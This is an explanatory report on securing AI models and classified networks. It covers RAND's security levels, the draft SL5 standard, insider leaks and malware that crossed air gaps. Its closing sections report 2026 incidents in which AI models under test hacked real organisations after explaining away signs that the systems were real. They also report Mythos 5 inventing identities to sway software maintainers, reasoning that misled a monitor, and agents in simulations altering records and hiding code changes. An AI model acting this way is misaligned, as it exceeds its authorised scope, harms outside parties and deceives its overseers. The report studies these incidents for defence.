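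Changing suppliers only partly deals with the problem. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". A buyer can measure refusals and write a limit into a contract, but hidden behaviour is harder to specify or count. OpenAI, Google and the others shape their models in training, as Anthropic does. Using several suppliers protects the department if one withdraws or falls behind, but it also means more opaque models to examine. Neither ruling is evidence about whether any of these models has a backdoor, because the judges were deciding what the law allowed the government to do.

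### What Mythos found in classified systems

While the department was removing Claude, other parts of the government were trying out Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 for defensive cybersecurity work and briefed officials from several agencies on it. By May the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using it.

On June 23 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The AP reported this in the context of cooperation between Anthropic and US agencies to test for weaknesses, so this was not an intrusion.

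Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger statement on June 11, in a brief remark at a Senate banking committee hearing. He said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press, so Warner's secondhand account lacks confirmation from Rudd.

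The difference between the two statements matters because testers find vulnerabilities in nearly every large system they examine, and many are minor or hard to exploit. Breaking into a system means getting past its defences. If Warner's account is accurate, a model defeated most of the protections that officials had judged good enough for the country's secrets, in less time than an accreditor would need to read the system's documentation. If only the official's account is accurate, the tests may have produced an ordinary list of repairs.

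Either account would be more informative with details of the test. A model has a far easier task if testers give it source code and an account inside the network than if it starts outside. It is also not public whether people guided the model, how serious the flaws were, or whether any of them led from one classification level to another. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the administration that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. They were arguing against restrictions on the models, which gave them a reason to play down the danger. If they are right, though, other countries can find the same flaws with other models.

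Officials who accredit a system assume some level of skill and patience in the attacker. They may accept a known weakness because a specialist team would need months to exploit it. If a model can do the same work in an afternoon, that reasoning fails, and the risk is greater than the one they accepted, even though the approval is still formally valid.

Accreditors usually think of a classified network as protecting secrets from outsiders and from users without permission. A highly capable model like Mythos, running on the network, would have legitimate access, would already be inside the outer defences, and would be good at finding flaws in the remaining ones. The malicious user that concerned the Air Force in 1972 was in much the same position. An existing authority to operate is weak evidence that the network could contain such a model, because the assessors probably weren't considering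 that question.

The reports also do not show that containment would fail. Flaws in a database or an operating system inside the network would not necessarily give a model a way out of it. Even a clever attacker cannot send data back through a one-way device with no return path, and agencies can repair the flaws a model finds. To learn whether the network could hold the model, testers would have to place it inside, have it try to cross the boundary, and record what it managed to do. The June accounts are not detailed enough to tell whether anyone did this. By June 24 parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This may have made further testing harder.

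### What outsiders cannot observe

The evidence in all these cases reached the public by accident or because someone had an interest in releasing it. Anthropic described the Pentagon's testing because it was suing the Pentagon. *The Intercept* learned what the military wanted from OpenAI by suing for government records. Unnamed officials disclosed the training plan and the Mythos findings. The public therefore knows most about Anthropic's models, which the department was removing, and least about the models that replaced them.

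Outsiders cannot see the test results, the conditions accrediting officials attached to their approvals, or the rules for which documents a model may read for each user. Nobody outside the government can count how often a model has shown someone a file above their clearance. The absence of reported leaks since 2024 is poor evidence that none occurred, because the people who would notice a leak are generally not allowed to discuss it.

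Developers may know little more than the public about how their models behave on classified networks. Anthropic had no access to the prompts or the risk scores, so if Claude had misbehaved on a secret network, the company would have learned of it only if the department chose to report it. Any record of the incident would be classified, so the engineers best able to explain it would need a clearance to read it.

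## Expert judgement: standards that apply classified practice to model weights

An accredited government network protects only the copy of a model that runs on it. The developer keeps the original weights on its own systems. The strictest standards for protecting those weights describe facilities that nobody had built when the standards were written. These standards are based largely on the judgement of people who have spent their careers attacking or defending secret systems.

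### How RAND arrived at five levels

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which the research organisation RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to reading a computer's radio emissions and seizing the building by force. An attack was included if RAND found evidence of its use on a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported non-public cases.

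RAND interviewed 32 experts, according to its methods chapter (31 according to its conclusion): six national security officials, six security specialists from industry, 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They scored attacks from 1 to 5 on how likely a single operation using the attack was to succeed against an average technology company. RAND showed them the draft scores, revised the scores and held workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore calls the published scores a conceptual "center of mass" rather than an average. It overruled experts who rated an attack infeasible when there were documented cases of it.

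The scores cover five classes of attacker, and each security level (SL) should withstand the matching class.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
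| SL5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND first put each defence at the lowest level whose attackers could carry out the attack it stops, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On the higher levels, opinions ranged from confidence that SL3's measures would stop anyone to doubt that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few tens at most. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

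The classes measure attackers by people, time and money, which made sense in 2024. If models speed up attacks as much as the accounts of Mythos suggest, a small criminal group may have moved up a class. A company that reached SL3 by the 2024 list would then be less safe than the label implies.

### What the draft SL5 standard copies

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, is trying to turn the top level, SL5, into detailed requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. An online copy updated on June 4 is still version 0.1 and has 43 controls. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

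The draft is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would earn more from what its best model discovers internally than from selling access to it, so it could accept keeping the model on an air-gapped network. The SL5 network has no public-facing parts, so the draft avoids the exception that a public chatbot needs, but only for models that the company keeps to itself. If the company also sold access to the same model, it would have to keep a second copy somewhere less protected, and thieves would target that copy. RAND's list of attacks includes those on less secure copies, and RAND recommended developing tamper-proof devices that could serve a model without releasing its weights.

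All the network's equipment must be in "Red Zones", which follow the US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms. The walls, floor and ceiling form a closed shell, normally without windows, and people enter through two doors that never open at the same time. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Lines between sites pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

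Electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. The draft requires the government's countermeasures, called TEMPEST, in every Red Zone. Racks that process protected weights need a further 100 decibels of shielding, which lets through one ten-billionth of a signal's power. One reason is that spies outside the building could pick up the signals. Thiergart and colleagues also mention that an advanced model might use its hardware's emissions as a covert channel, varying them to send hidden messages.

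Staff fall into five "sensitivity levels", from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Two people, including at least one custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

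A private company cannot copy everything, so the draft replaces several things that only a government can supply.

| Classified practice | Replacement in the draft |
|---|---|
| Classified information | Models and secrets that the company designates |
| Government clearance | The company's highest sensitivity level |
| Official background form | A similar form, checked against sources open to private firms |
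| Encryption devices certified by the NSA | Commercial devices that meet a public federal standard |
| Government accrediting official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |

The last replacement, self-certification instead of government accreditation, is the weakest because a company's security officer works for the executives who want the facility to open on time. The draft itself lists as unresolved whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with accreditation.

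### The inner zone and its cap on outgoing data

The air-gapped network contains smaller zones called *weight enclaves*. Everything that needs direct access to the weights, such as training and answering queries, happens there. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Experiments designed by the models run in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

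Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how fast data can leave. The limit slows all outgoing data equally, so it doesn't depend on detecting leaks. It therefore holds against a hostile model or an insider who controls the enclave's software. The replay checks on chatbot answers require more assumptions, including a trusted copy of the model and honest servers that nearly always agree.

RAND had proposed earlier versions of the cap. At SL4, hardware would limit network output to perhaps 5% of the weights' size per year. At SL5, people could carry at most 50 gigabytes a month out of an isolated network, and only after several others had approved it. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year at SL4 and 600 at SL5. The SL5 cap lets out more data than the SL4 cap for any model smaller than 12 terabytes, so much of the protection at SL5 has to come from the people who approve each transfer.

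Thieves may not need a full copy either. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. If the one-terabyte model uses 16 bits per weight, rounding reduces it to 250 gigabytes, and a quarter of that is about 63 gigabytes. A thief could extract that much within the SL5 allowance in under six weeks. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size. Under that assumption, the one-terabyte model's SL4 allowance would fall to 5 gigabytes a year.

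The 2026 draft gives no figures and leaves each company to set its own. It states the assumption behind the cap: the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the company needs some other control.

Automated research makes that assumption harder to defend. A cap of 50 gigabytes a year is about 12,700 bits per second. If each copy of a model writes 50 units of text a second at 17 bits each, the cap leaves room for the complete text of only 15 copies, or several times more with compression. A company that automates its research might run thousands. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning before its answers leave, combining results, and sending out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. If only one unit of text in a thousand has to leave, the same cap is enough for 15,000 copies.

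RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some considered them extremely useful and barely disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different workplaces, since a team that needs a few numbers from each experiment would hardly notice the cap, while one that needs whole transcripts would reach it immediately. RAND also warned that the cap may stop being workable if models much smaller than today's become dangerous.

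### Questions the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and are unsure whether it can ever be good enough. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. The draft does not settle how to screen foreign citizens.

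An air-gapped laboratory also needs text and code from outside. The draft requires all of it to stay in a separate staging area until software has checked it for content meant to corrupt or hijack a model. People then review what the software flags, or a sample of it. The draft concedes that today's best detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Human review catches little of what the detectors miss, because reviewers mainly see what has been flagged. Under Biba's rules, this data would remain untrustworthy whatever the detectors reported.

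The third question concerns training across several sites. Data centres training the same model continually exchange updates, which for a large model can be about as big as the weights. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so staff would have to carry the updates on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging them once a day for some kinds of training, but call this speculative. They ask whether any long-distance line, even with several encryption devices in a row, could be safe from a determined state. If no line could be, a company may have to put all the chips for a training run in one place.

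The draft also depends on AI chips that companies could not yet buy. These chips would block the computer they are installed in from accessing their memory, even if an attacker controlled that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and manufacturers do not claim that commercial designs resist physical attack. Chip designers need years to add such features.

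### The model as an insider

According to *Lisa Thiergart*, Foresight Institute's profile of the draft's lead author, the task force also wants to contain loss-of-control risks to buy time for alignment research. The draft describes misaligned models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. It leaves measures specific to them to later versions, on the grounds that defences against such models overlap substantially with defences against states.

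The physical measures also help contain a model, because the air gap, the shielding and the cap limit what can leave, whoever is trying to send it. The measures for staff are poorly suited to a model, which has no employment history to investigate and no referees to interview. Two copies of the same model also can't replace the two people who approve an operation, because the copies share the same flaws.

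The bigger gap concerns sabotage by the protected model. At a company that automates its research, that model designs experiments and writes much of the code, possibly including code for the enclave. A cap on outgoing data would not stop the model from adding a subtle flaw to its successor's training. The draft's requirement to test and sign all enclave code helps, but testers would have to catch flaws deliberately inserted by a model that may be better at programming than they are.

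### Ideas that leave in a conversation

A competitor that learns how a company trains its models may not need the models' weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, which it defines as techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of such improvements.

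The paper lists 44 attacks, of which 38 come from the earlier work and six are new, such as looking over someone's shoulder and getting an employee to reveal information in conversation. Its evidence comes from 20 experts, ten who attended a workshop in May 2025 and ten who contributed remotely. They were most concerned about people, including staff who give away information at conferences or in casual conversation.

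Participants thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this to such ideas lacking a natural "size defense". A cap on data transfers of 50 gigabytes a year would let a page of text through in about two seconds, and a lower cap wouldn't help much because researchers remember the idea when they leave work.

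A thief can use stolen weights immediately but gets only one model from them. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains later, but applying it takes chips, data and engineers.

The main defence they recommend is compartments, so that no single leak reveals everything. At the second of their five levels, teams have an informal practice of sharing sensitive work only with people who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with code names and authorisation lists, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the insights remotely, and there may be living quarters on site.

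The fifth level's compartments are designed to stop individuals from combining ideas from different areas, which is how AI researchers often make progress. AI assistants also undermine the compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show one team's secrets to another. Limiting what the assistant retrieves to material the user is allowed to see would solve this, as long as nobody trains the assistant on material from several compartments.

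### What companies have committed to

The draft standard lists Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, among its contributors. It states that being listed does not imply endorsement, so their contributions are not evidence that either company has adopted the standard.

Published commitments have been far more modest. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* examined the safety frameworks that two companies had published by 2025. Google DeepMind planned to raise its security to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By RAND's definitions, SL2 protects against a lone professional with $10,000 but not against a crime syndicate or an insider. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI's framework committed the company to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological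 or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Companies revise these frameworks often, so the comparison may be out of date. Nevo also led the RAND work and was arguing for a large government programme. Companies may be more secure than they have committed to be, since they have good reason not to publish details of their defences.

Anthropic has published design principles for *confidential inference*, which means running a model inside protected hardware that hides the weights and the customer's data from the machine's operators. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this protection was an important next step. But design principles do not establish how much of a company's service works that way.

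According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at AI companies does not meet SL5, and on their present path the companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

### The case for starting now, and the objections

Nevo argues for building now because the United States would need years to become able to protect AI models from other states, even if national security suddenly depended on it. Companies will not close the gap on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo wants the government to develop the tools and facilities first and decide later whether to use them. The first step would be small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*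 (2026), NIST has already released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, in response to the Trump administration's call for high-security standards.

Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars by Nevo's estimate, and they might never be needed. The pilots would cost less, could be used for sensitive government work in the meantime, and could house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Nevo gives no breakdown of the full-scale estimate, so the pilots would also be useful for showing whether it is realistic. The RAF's stores system shows the risk of going straight to full scale.

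Many researchers would object more to the loss of speed. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights, which its SL3 rules already forbid on ordinary networks. To limit the slowdown, the SL5 draft lets people write and test code freely outside the enclaves. The task force also argues that companies can prepare for SL5 without putting it into effect. That argument is only partly convincing, because staff who have never worked under these rules would have to learn them within six months, probably during an emergency.

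Secrecy also has drawbacks for outsiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some insights do more good when shared, and they take no position on which ones a company should protect. At their stricter levels, the company would review what staff publish and restrict where they travel. Such rules can also hide wrongdoing, which is partly why the framework includes protected whistleblower channels from the second level up. But a whistleblower in a small compartment sees only part of what the company is doing.

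Finally, a company that relies on the government for vetting, encryption devices and counterintelligence gives the government leverage over it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how quickly such a relationship can deteriorate. The draft therefore offers private substitutes wherever it can, but it expresses doubt that private vetting is enough, so a company may have to choose between depending on the government and falling short of SL5. RAND adds that companies will find it much harder to protect weights from their own country's intelligence services if those services are willing to use the state's power at home.

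### Judgement before a test

The experts' evidence is strongest on what can go wrong. RAND found real examples of nearly all the attacks it lists, so a company that ignores one of them takes a known risk. It is much harder to judge how well a complete set of defences would hold. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. These experts may be right that outsiders underestimate the danger, but outsiders cannot check.

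The various standards also support one another less than they seem to, because they are partly the work of the same people. Nevo is an author of both RAND reports and the essay calling for a sprint. Three of the people RAND thanked in 2024, Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, also helped with the SL5 draft.

Some of the numbers in these standards are conventions that look more precise than they are, as did the government's 1985 risk index. RAND asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each of eight layers stopped nine attacks in ten, independently of the others, one attack in 100 million would get through. That calculation would be wrong if one corrupt administrator had access to several layers, or if all the layers used a chip with the same flaw.

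Tests could replace some of this guesswork even before anyone builds a full-scale facility. RAND recommends having software inside the protected zone repeatedly try to copy itself out, and hiring attackers who start with an employee's credentials. The NIST control behind the SL5 cap also calls for regular tests of whether data can escape, though the draft lets each company decide how often to run them. A successful escape would prove that a particular defence had failed, but a failed attempt would be weaker evidence that the defences work, because few test teams can match 1,000 specialists with a billion dollars.

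## Case reports: insiders, crossed air gaps and models that left their test environments

Breaches have tested several of the defences in these standards. Cleared staff have taken secrets out, malware has crossed air gaps, and in 2026 AI models that companies were testing reached other organisations' computers. Official reviews, court records and company statements describe the rule in force in each case, the assumptions behind it and what went wrong.

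### Insiders with clearances

In 2009 and 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. Most came from the Pentagon's Secret network, which runs system high, so the software let Manning open cables from embassies around the world. The State Department had put the cables there because investigators had partly blamed the September 11 attacks on agencies' failure to share information.

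The label rules would not have stopped Manning from copying the files onto discs. Manning was cleared to read them, and a disc that holds Secret files is itself Secret, so the copying moved no information to a lower level. The leak happened when Manning carried the discs out of the building, where the computer could not enforce the rules. A court-martial convicted Manning in 2013 and imposed a 35-year sentence, which President Obama commuted in 2017.

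Edward Snowden took files from the NSA in 2012 and 2013 while working for contractors in Hawaii, for part of that time as a system administrator. A 2016 review by the House Intelligence Committee gave investigators' estimate that he had removed 1.5 million documents. Snowden and the journalist Barton Gellman, who had reported on the files, disputed parts of the review. No court has examined the evidence, because Snowden has stayed in Russia since the United States charged him. System administrators need access to other people's files to back them up and to repair the machines that hold them. This makes them like Bell's trusted subjects, who are exempt from the rules on the assumption that they will not abuse the exemption.

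Jack Teixeira, who posted classified reports to a chat group in 2022 and 2023, maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance because the network he looked after carried Top Secret data. According to the Air Force inspector general's report of December 2023, supervisors noticed several times that he was looking at intelligence his job did not require. They told him to stop, but some of those who knew most did not report all they knew because they feared that security officials would overreact. Nobody controlled what the night shift printed. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

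All three had a clearance high enough for the networks they used, and the networks checked little else. Judging whether they needed a particular file for their work was mostly left to habit and colleagues.

### What changed, and what recurred

After Manning, the military disabled writing to discs and drives on most machines on the Secret network. A 2011 presidential order required agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect insider threats. After Snowden, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for some administrators' work and promised to cut the number of people with special privileges. A 2016 report by the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had neither effectively reduced that number nor fully introduced the technology to monitor those users. In the month of that report, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking classified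 material home for about 20 years.

After Teixeira, the Pentagon ordered closer control of Top Secret rooms and better detection of personal electronic devices. Both measures are sensible, but they address only the method the last insider used. The underlying problem was that one person could read far more than the job required, and 13 years of reform between Manning and Teixeira did not fix it. Narrower compartments would limit how much any one insider can take, but they would also bring back some of the barriers that agencies removed after 2001.

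### Theft from AI companies

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips, software and data centres that Google uses for AI, while setting up his own company in China. Prosecutors said that the copying began in May 2022 and that Google did not question him about it until December 2023. He had access to Google's network as an employee, much as Manning had access to the Secret network.

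Ding took designs, not model weights, which fits the concern of RAND's experts that ideas aren't protected by their size as weights are. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text is about 6 megabytes. A cap of 50 gigabytes a year on outgoing data would allow that much in about an hour. The vetting tiers in the SL5 draft might have helped more, if rescreening had uncovered the Chinese company.

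Other accusations rest on less evidence. The AI company xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential information before moving to a competitor. The complaint gives only xAI's side and does not establish that anything was stolen.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without an insider, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. AI companies call this *distillation* and routinely do it with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the same month Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini.

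Customers could read Claude's answers, but their contract barred them from using those answers to train competing models. Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China. Nothing in the system enforced the ban on training, because a question asked to collect training data may look like any other question.

A limit per account is weak protection, because sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The earlier estimate was that leaking a one-terabyte model through its answers would take about a billion answers. The accused companies had collected about a sixtieth of that number and presumably thought the answers worth having. How much ability they gained is unknown, because the number of exchanges measures only effort. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with the companies it named.

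### Malware that crossed air gaps

In 2008 a malicious program called agent.btz spread through the US military's networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that it had started with an infected flash drive in a military laptop in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code there. The clean-up took about 14 months. Lynn called the result a beachhead from which data could be sent to foreign servers, but he did not report that any secrets had left, and the public record does not show that any did.

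Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. It spread partly through removable drives, and it did not need to get any data out to do its damage. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also spread well beyond its target. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, about 40% of them outside Iran.

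Both programs moved from Low to High, the direction in which Bell-LaPadula's secrecy rules allow information, including malware, to flow. A data diode pointing into the protected network would also have let them in, though it would have stopped agent.btz from sending anything back. Biba's integrity rules would have forbidden a trusted controller to read from an untrusted drive. An air gap by itself enforces neither set of rules, and people still have to carry software updates and reports across it.

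*Jumping the Air Gap*, a 2021 survey by Alexis Dorais-Joncas and Facundo Muñoz of the security company ESET, covers every publicly documented set of malicious tools built to attack air-gapped networks. It identifies 17 over 15 years, all of which used USB drives to carry data across the gap. None was known to use sound, radio emissions or the other physical signals that academic researchers have demonstrated in the laboratory.

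Those signals may still be dangerous, because security companies find malware by scanning files on computers and drives and would miss a radio transmission. But the survey suggests that a company with limited money should start by securing its drives. Under the SL5 draft, racks are shielded against emissions, but staff also carry encrypted drives between training sites, and encryption doesn't protect against malicious code that was already on a drive.

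### Models that reached real systems during tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over five days an agent broke into several outside computers to reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for the answers to its test. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents.

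Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The company found the break-ins among 141,006 test runs. The models had been working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The testing company Irregular had built the environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, machines that should have been sealed off had live internet access, and neither company knew.

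That search missed some records. While collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a fourth incident from January. The table combines the two accounts.

| Claude model | Runs | What it reached | How the run went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Third parties' systems | Attacked after failing to find a way to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised the company as real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
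| Mythos 5 | 1 | A public software repository, 15 systems that installed its malicious package, and a security firm's database | Mostly described its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped when it concluded that the system was real |

Anthropic's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access but did not list which systems the model could attack. The only limit was therefore that description, which was false. In effect, a person had labelled the whole internet "simulated". A wrong label on a file causes the same kind of failure, because a reference monitor enforces the label whether or not it is correct.

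The models needed no special skill to get out because the connection was open, and they broke into the real systems through weaknesses such as poor passwords. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also contrasts OpenAI's case with the other companies' configuration errors. Checking the settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not OpenAI's.

### Concealment, and the models' explanations

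In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September it judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. It added that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

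Tests on Mythos 5 supported the change. Anthropic showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. Adding clues that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but not much less likely to continue. When the output included a line stating outright that a server was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned the original way of uploading the package, although in 22% of the continuations it looked for a simulated alternative.

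Anthropic found no deleted records or cover story, but this finding about concealment is narrow, because nobody had told Claude to hide its actions and it wrote its reasoning and commands into a transcript that Anthropic could read. The model's account of itself was also not fully reliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when told that operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Using tools that examine the model's internal workings, Anthropic also found weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

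That account also misled an automatic monitor that Anthropic ran over the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed. For the internal research model the reasoning helped, because the monitor detected the incident only where the model had written that it had caused harm. Neither including the reasoning nor removing it gives better results in every case.

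### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes its explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model, Muse Spark, then exploited a security flaw at another company. Meta told Fortune it would publish a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular (Willison, 2026). Neither company's statement is nearly as detailed as Anthropic's, so it is hard to say whether their models had also received false information about the internet.

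ComplexDiscovery also links Irregular to an OpenAI incident, separate from the Hugging Face one, so four developers had trouble at the same supplier. Compared with four independent failures, these incidents are weaker evidence that models in general tend to leave test environments, but stronger evidence that a shared contractor can undermine several companies' precautions at once. As in the cascade problem, an official who approved only a developer's own systems would not have seen the risk.

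The British government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the worst episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. The attempts failed, and the institute reported that no model had left its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. ComplexDiscovery warns against confusing unsanctioned actions with sandbox escapes, because an agent can go beyond its instructions without crossing any technical boundary.

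In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) referred to the models' "successful efforts" to gain unauthorized internet access, although by Meta's account someone had left the access open. The office also called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules. The call for containment requirements is still sound, because a required check of the connection would have caught the mistake.

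### The measures taken

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its cybersecurity tests and restarted them with a program that watches for attempts to leave the environment, or for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also set requirements for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

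- The environment has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers first have the model try to get out, under close supervision and without internet access.
- They confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for other ways to do it.
- The instructions say what the model may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access".
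- A monitor that knows the permitted scope ends any run that goes beyond it.

Most of this would have been familiar to an accreditor in the 1980s. It was already standard to check a boundary before use, limit what passes by default and assume that the program inside is hostile. The test environments lacked these protections because they contained only fictional data and so seemed to have nothing to protect. Multilevel security is meant to keep secrets at High from reaching Low, but here the danger was the program itself, and the people at risk were outside the test environment.

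A review of recent internal tests found more configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. The problem also extended beyond cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on its own web tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and their effects minimal. It still cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta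 de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

That last step is an air gap, adopted after finer controls had failed. It makes the tests safer but less realistic, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use.

### Where a model resembles a cleared insider

An AI agent inside a company has the kind of access that made Manning and Snowden dangerous. It can read what its task requires, and usually much more, without breaking any flow rule. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the threat as a model using its access to exploit or tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. In simulations described on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic has observed agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These are integrity violations, which a cap on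 outgoing data would not prevent.

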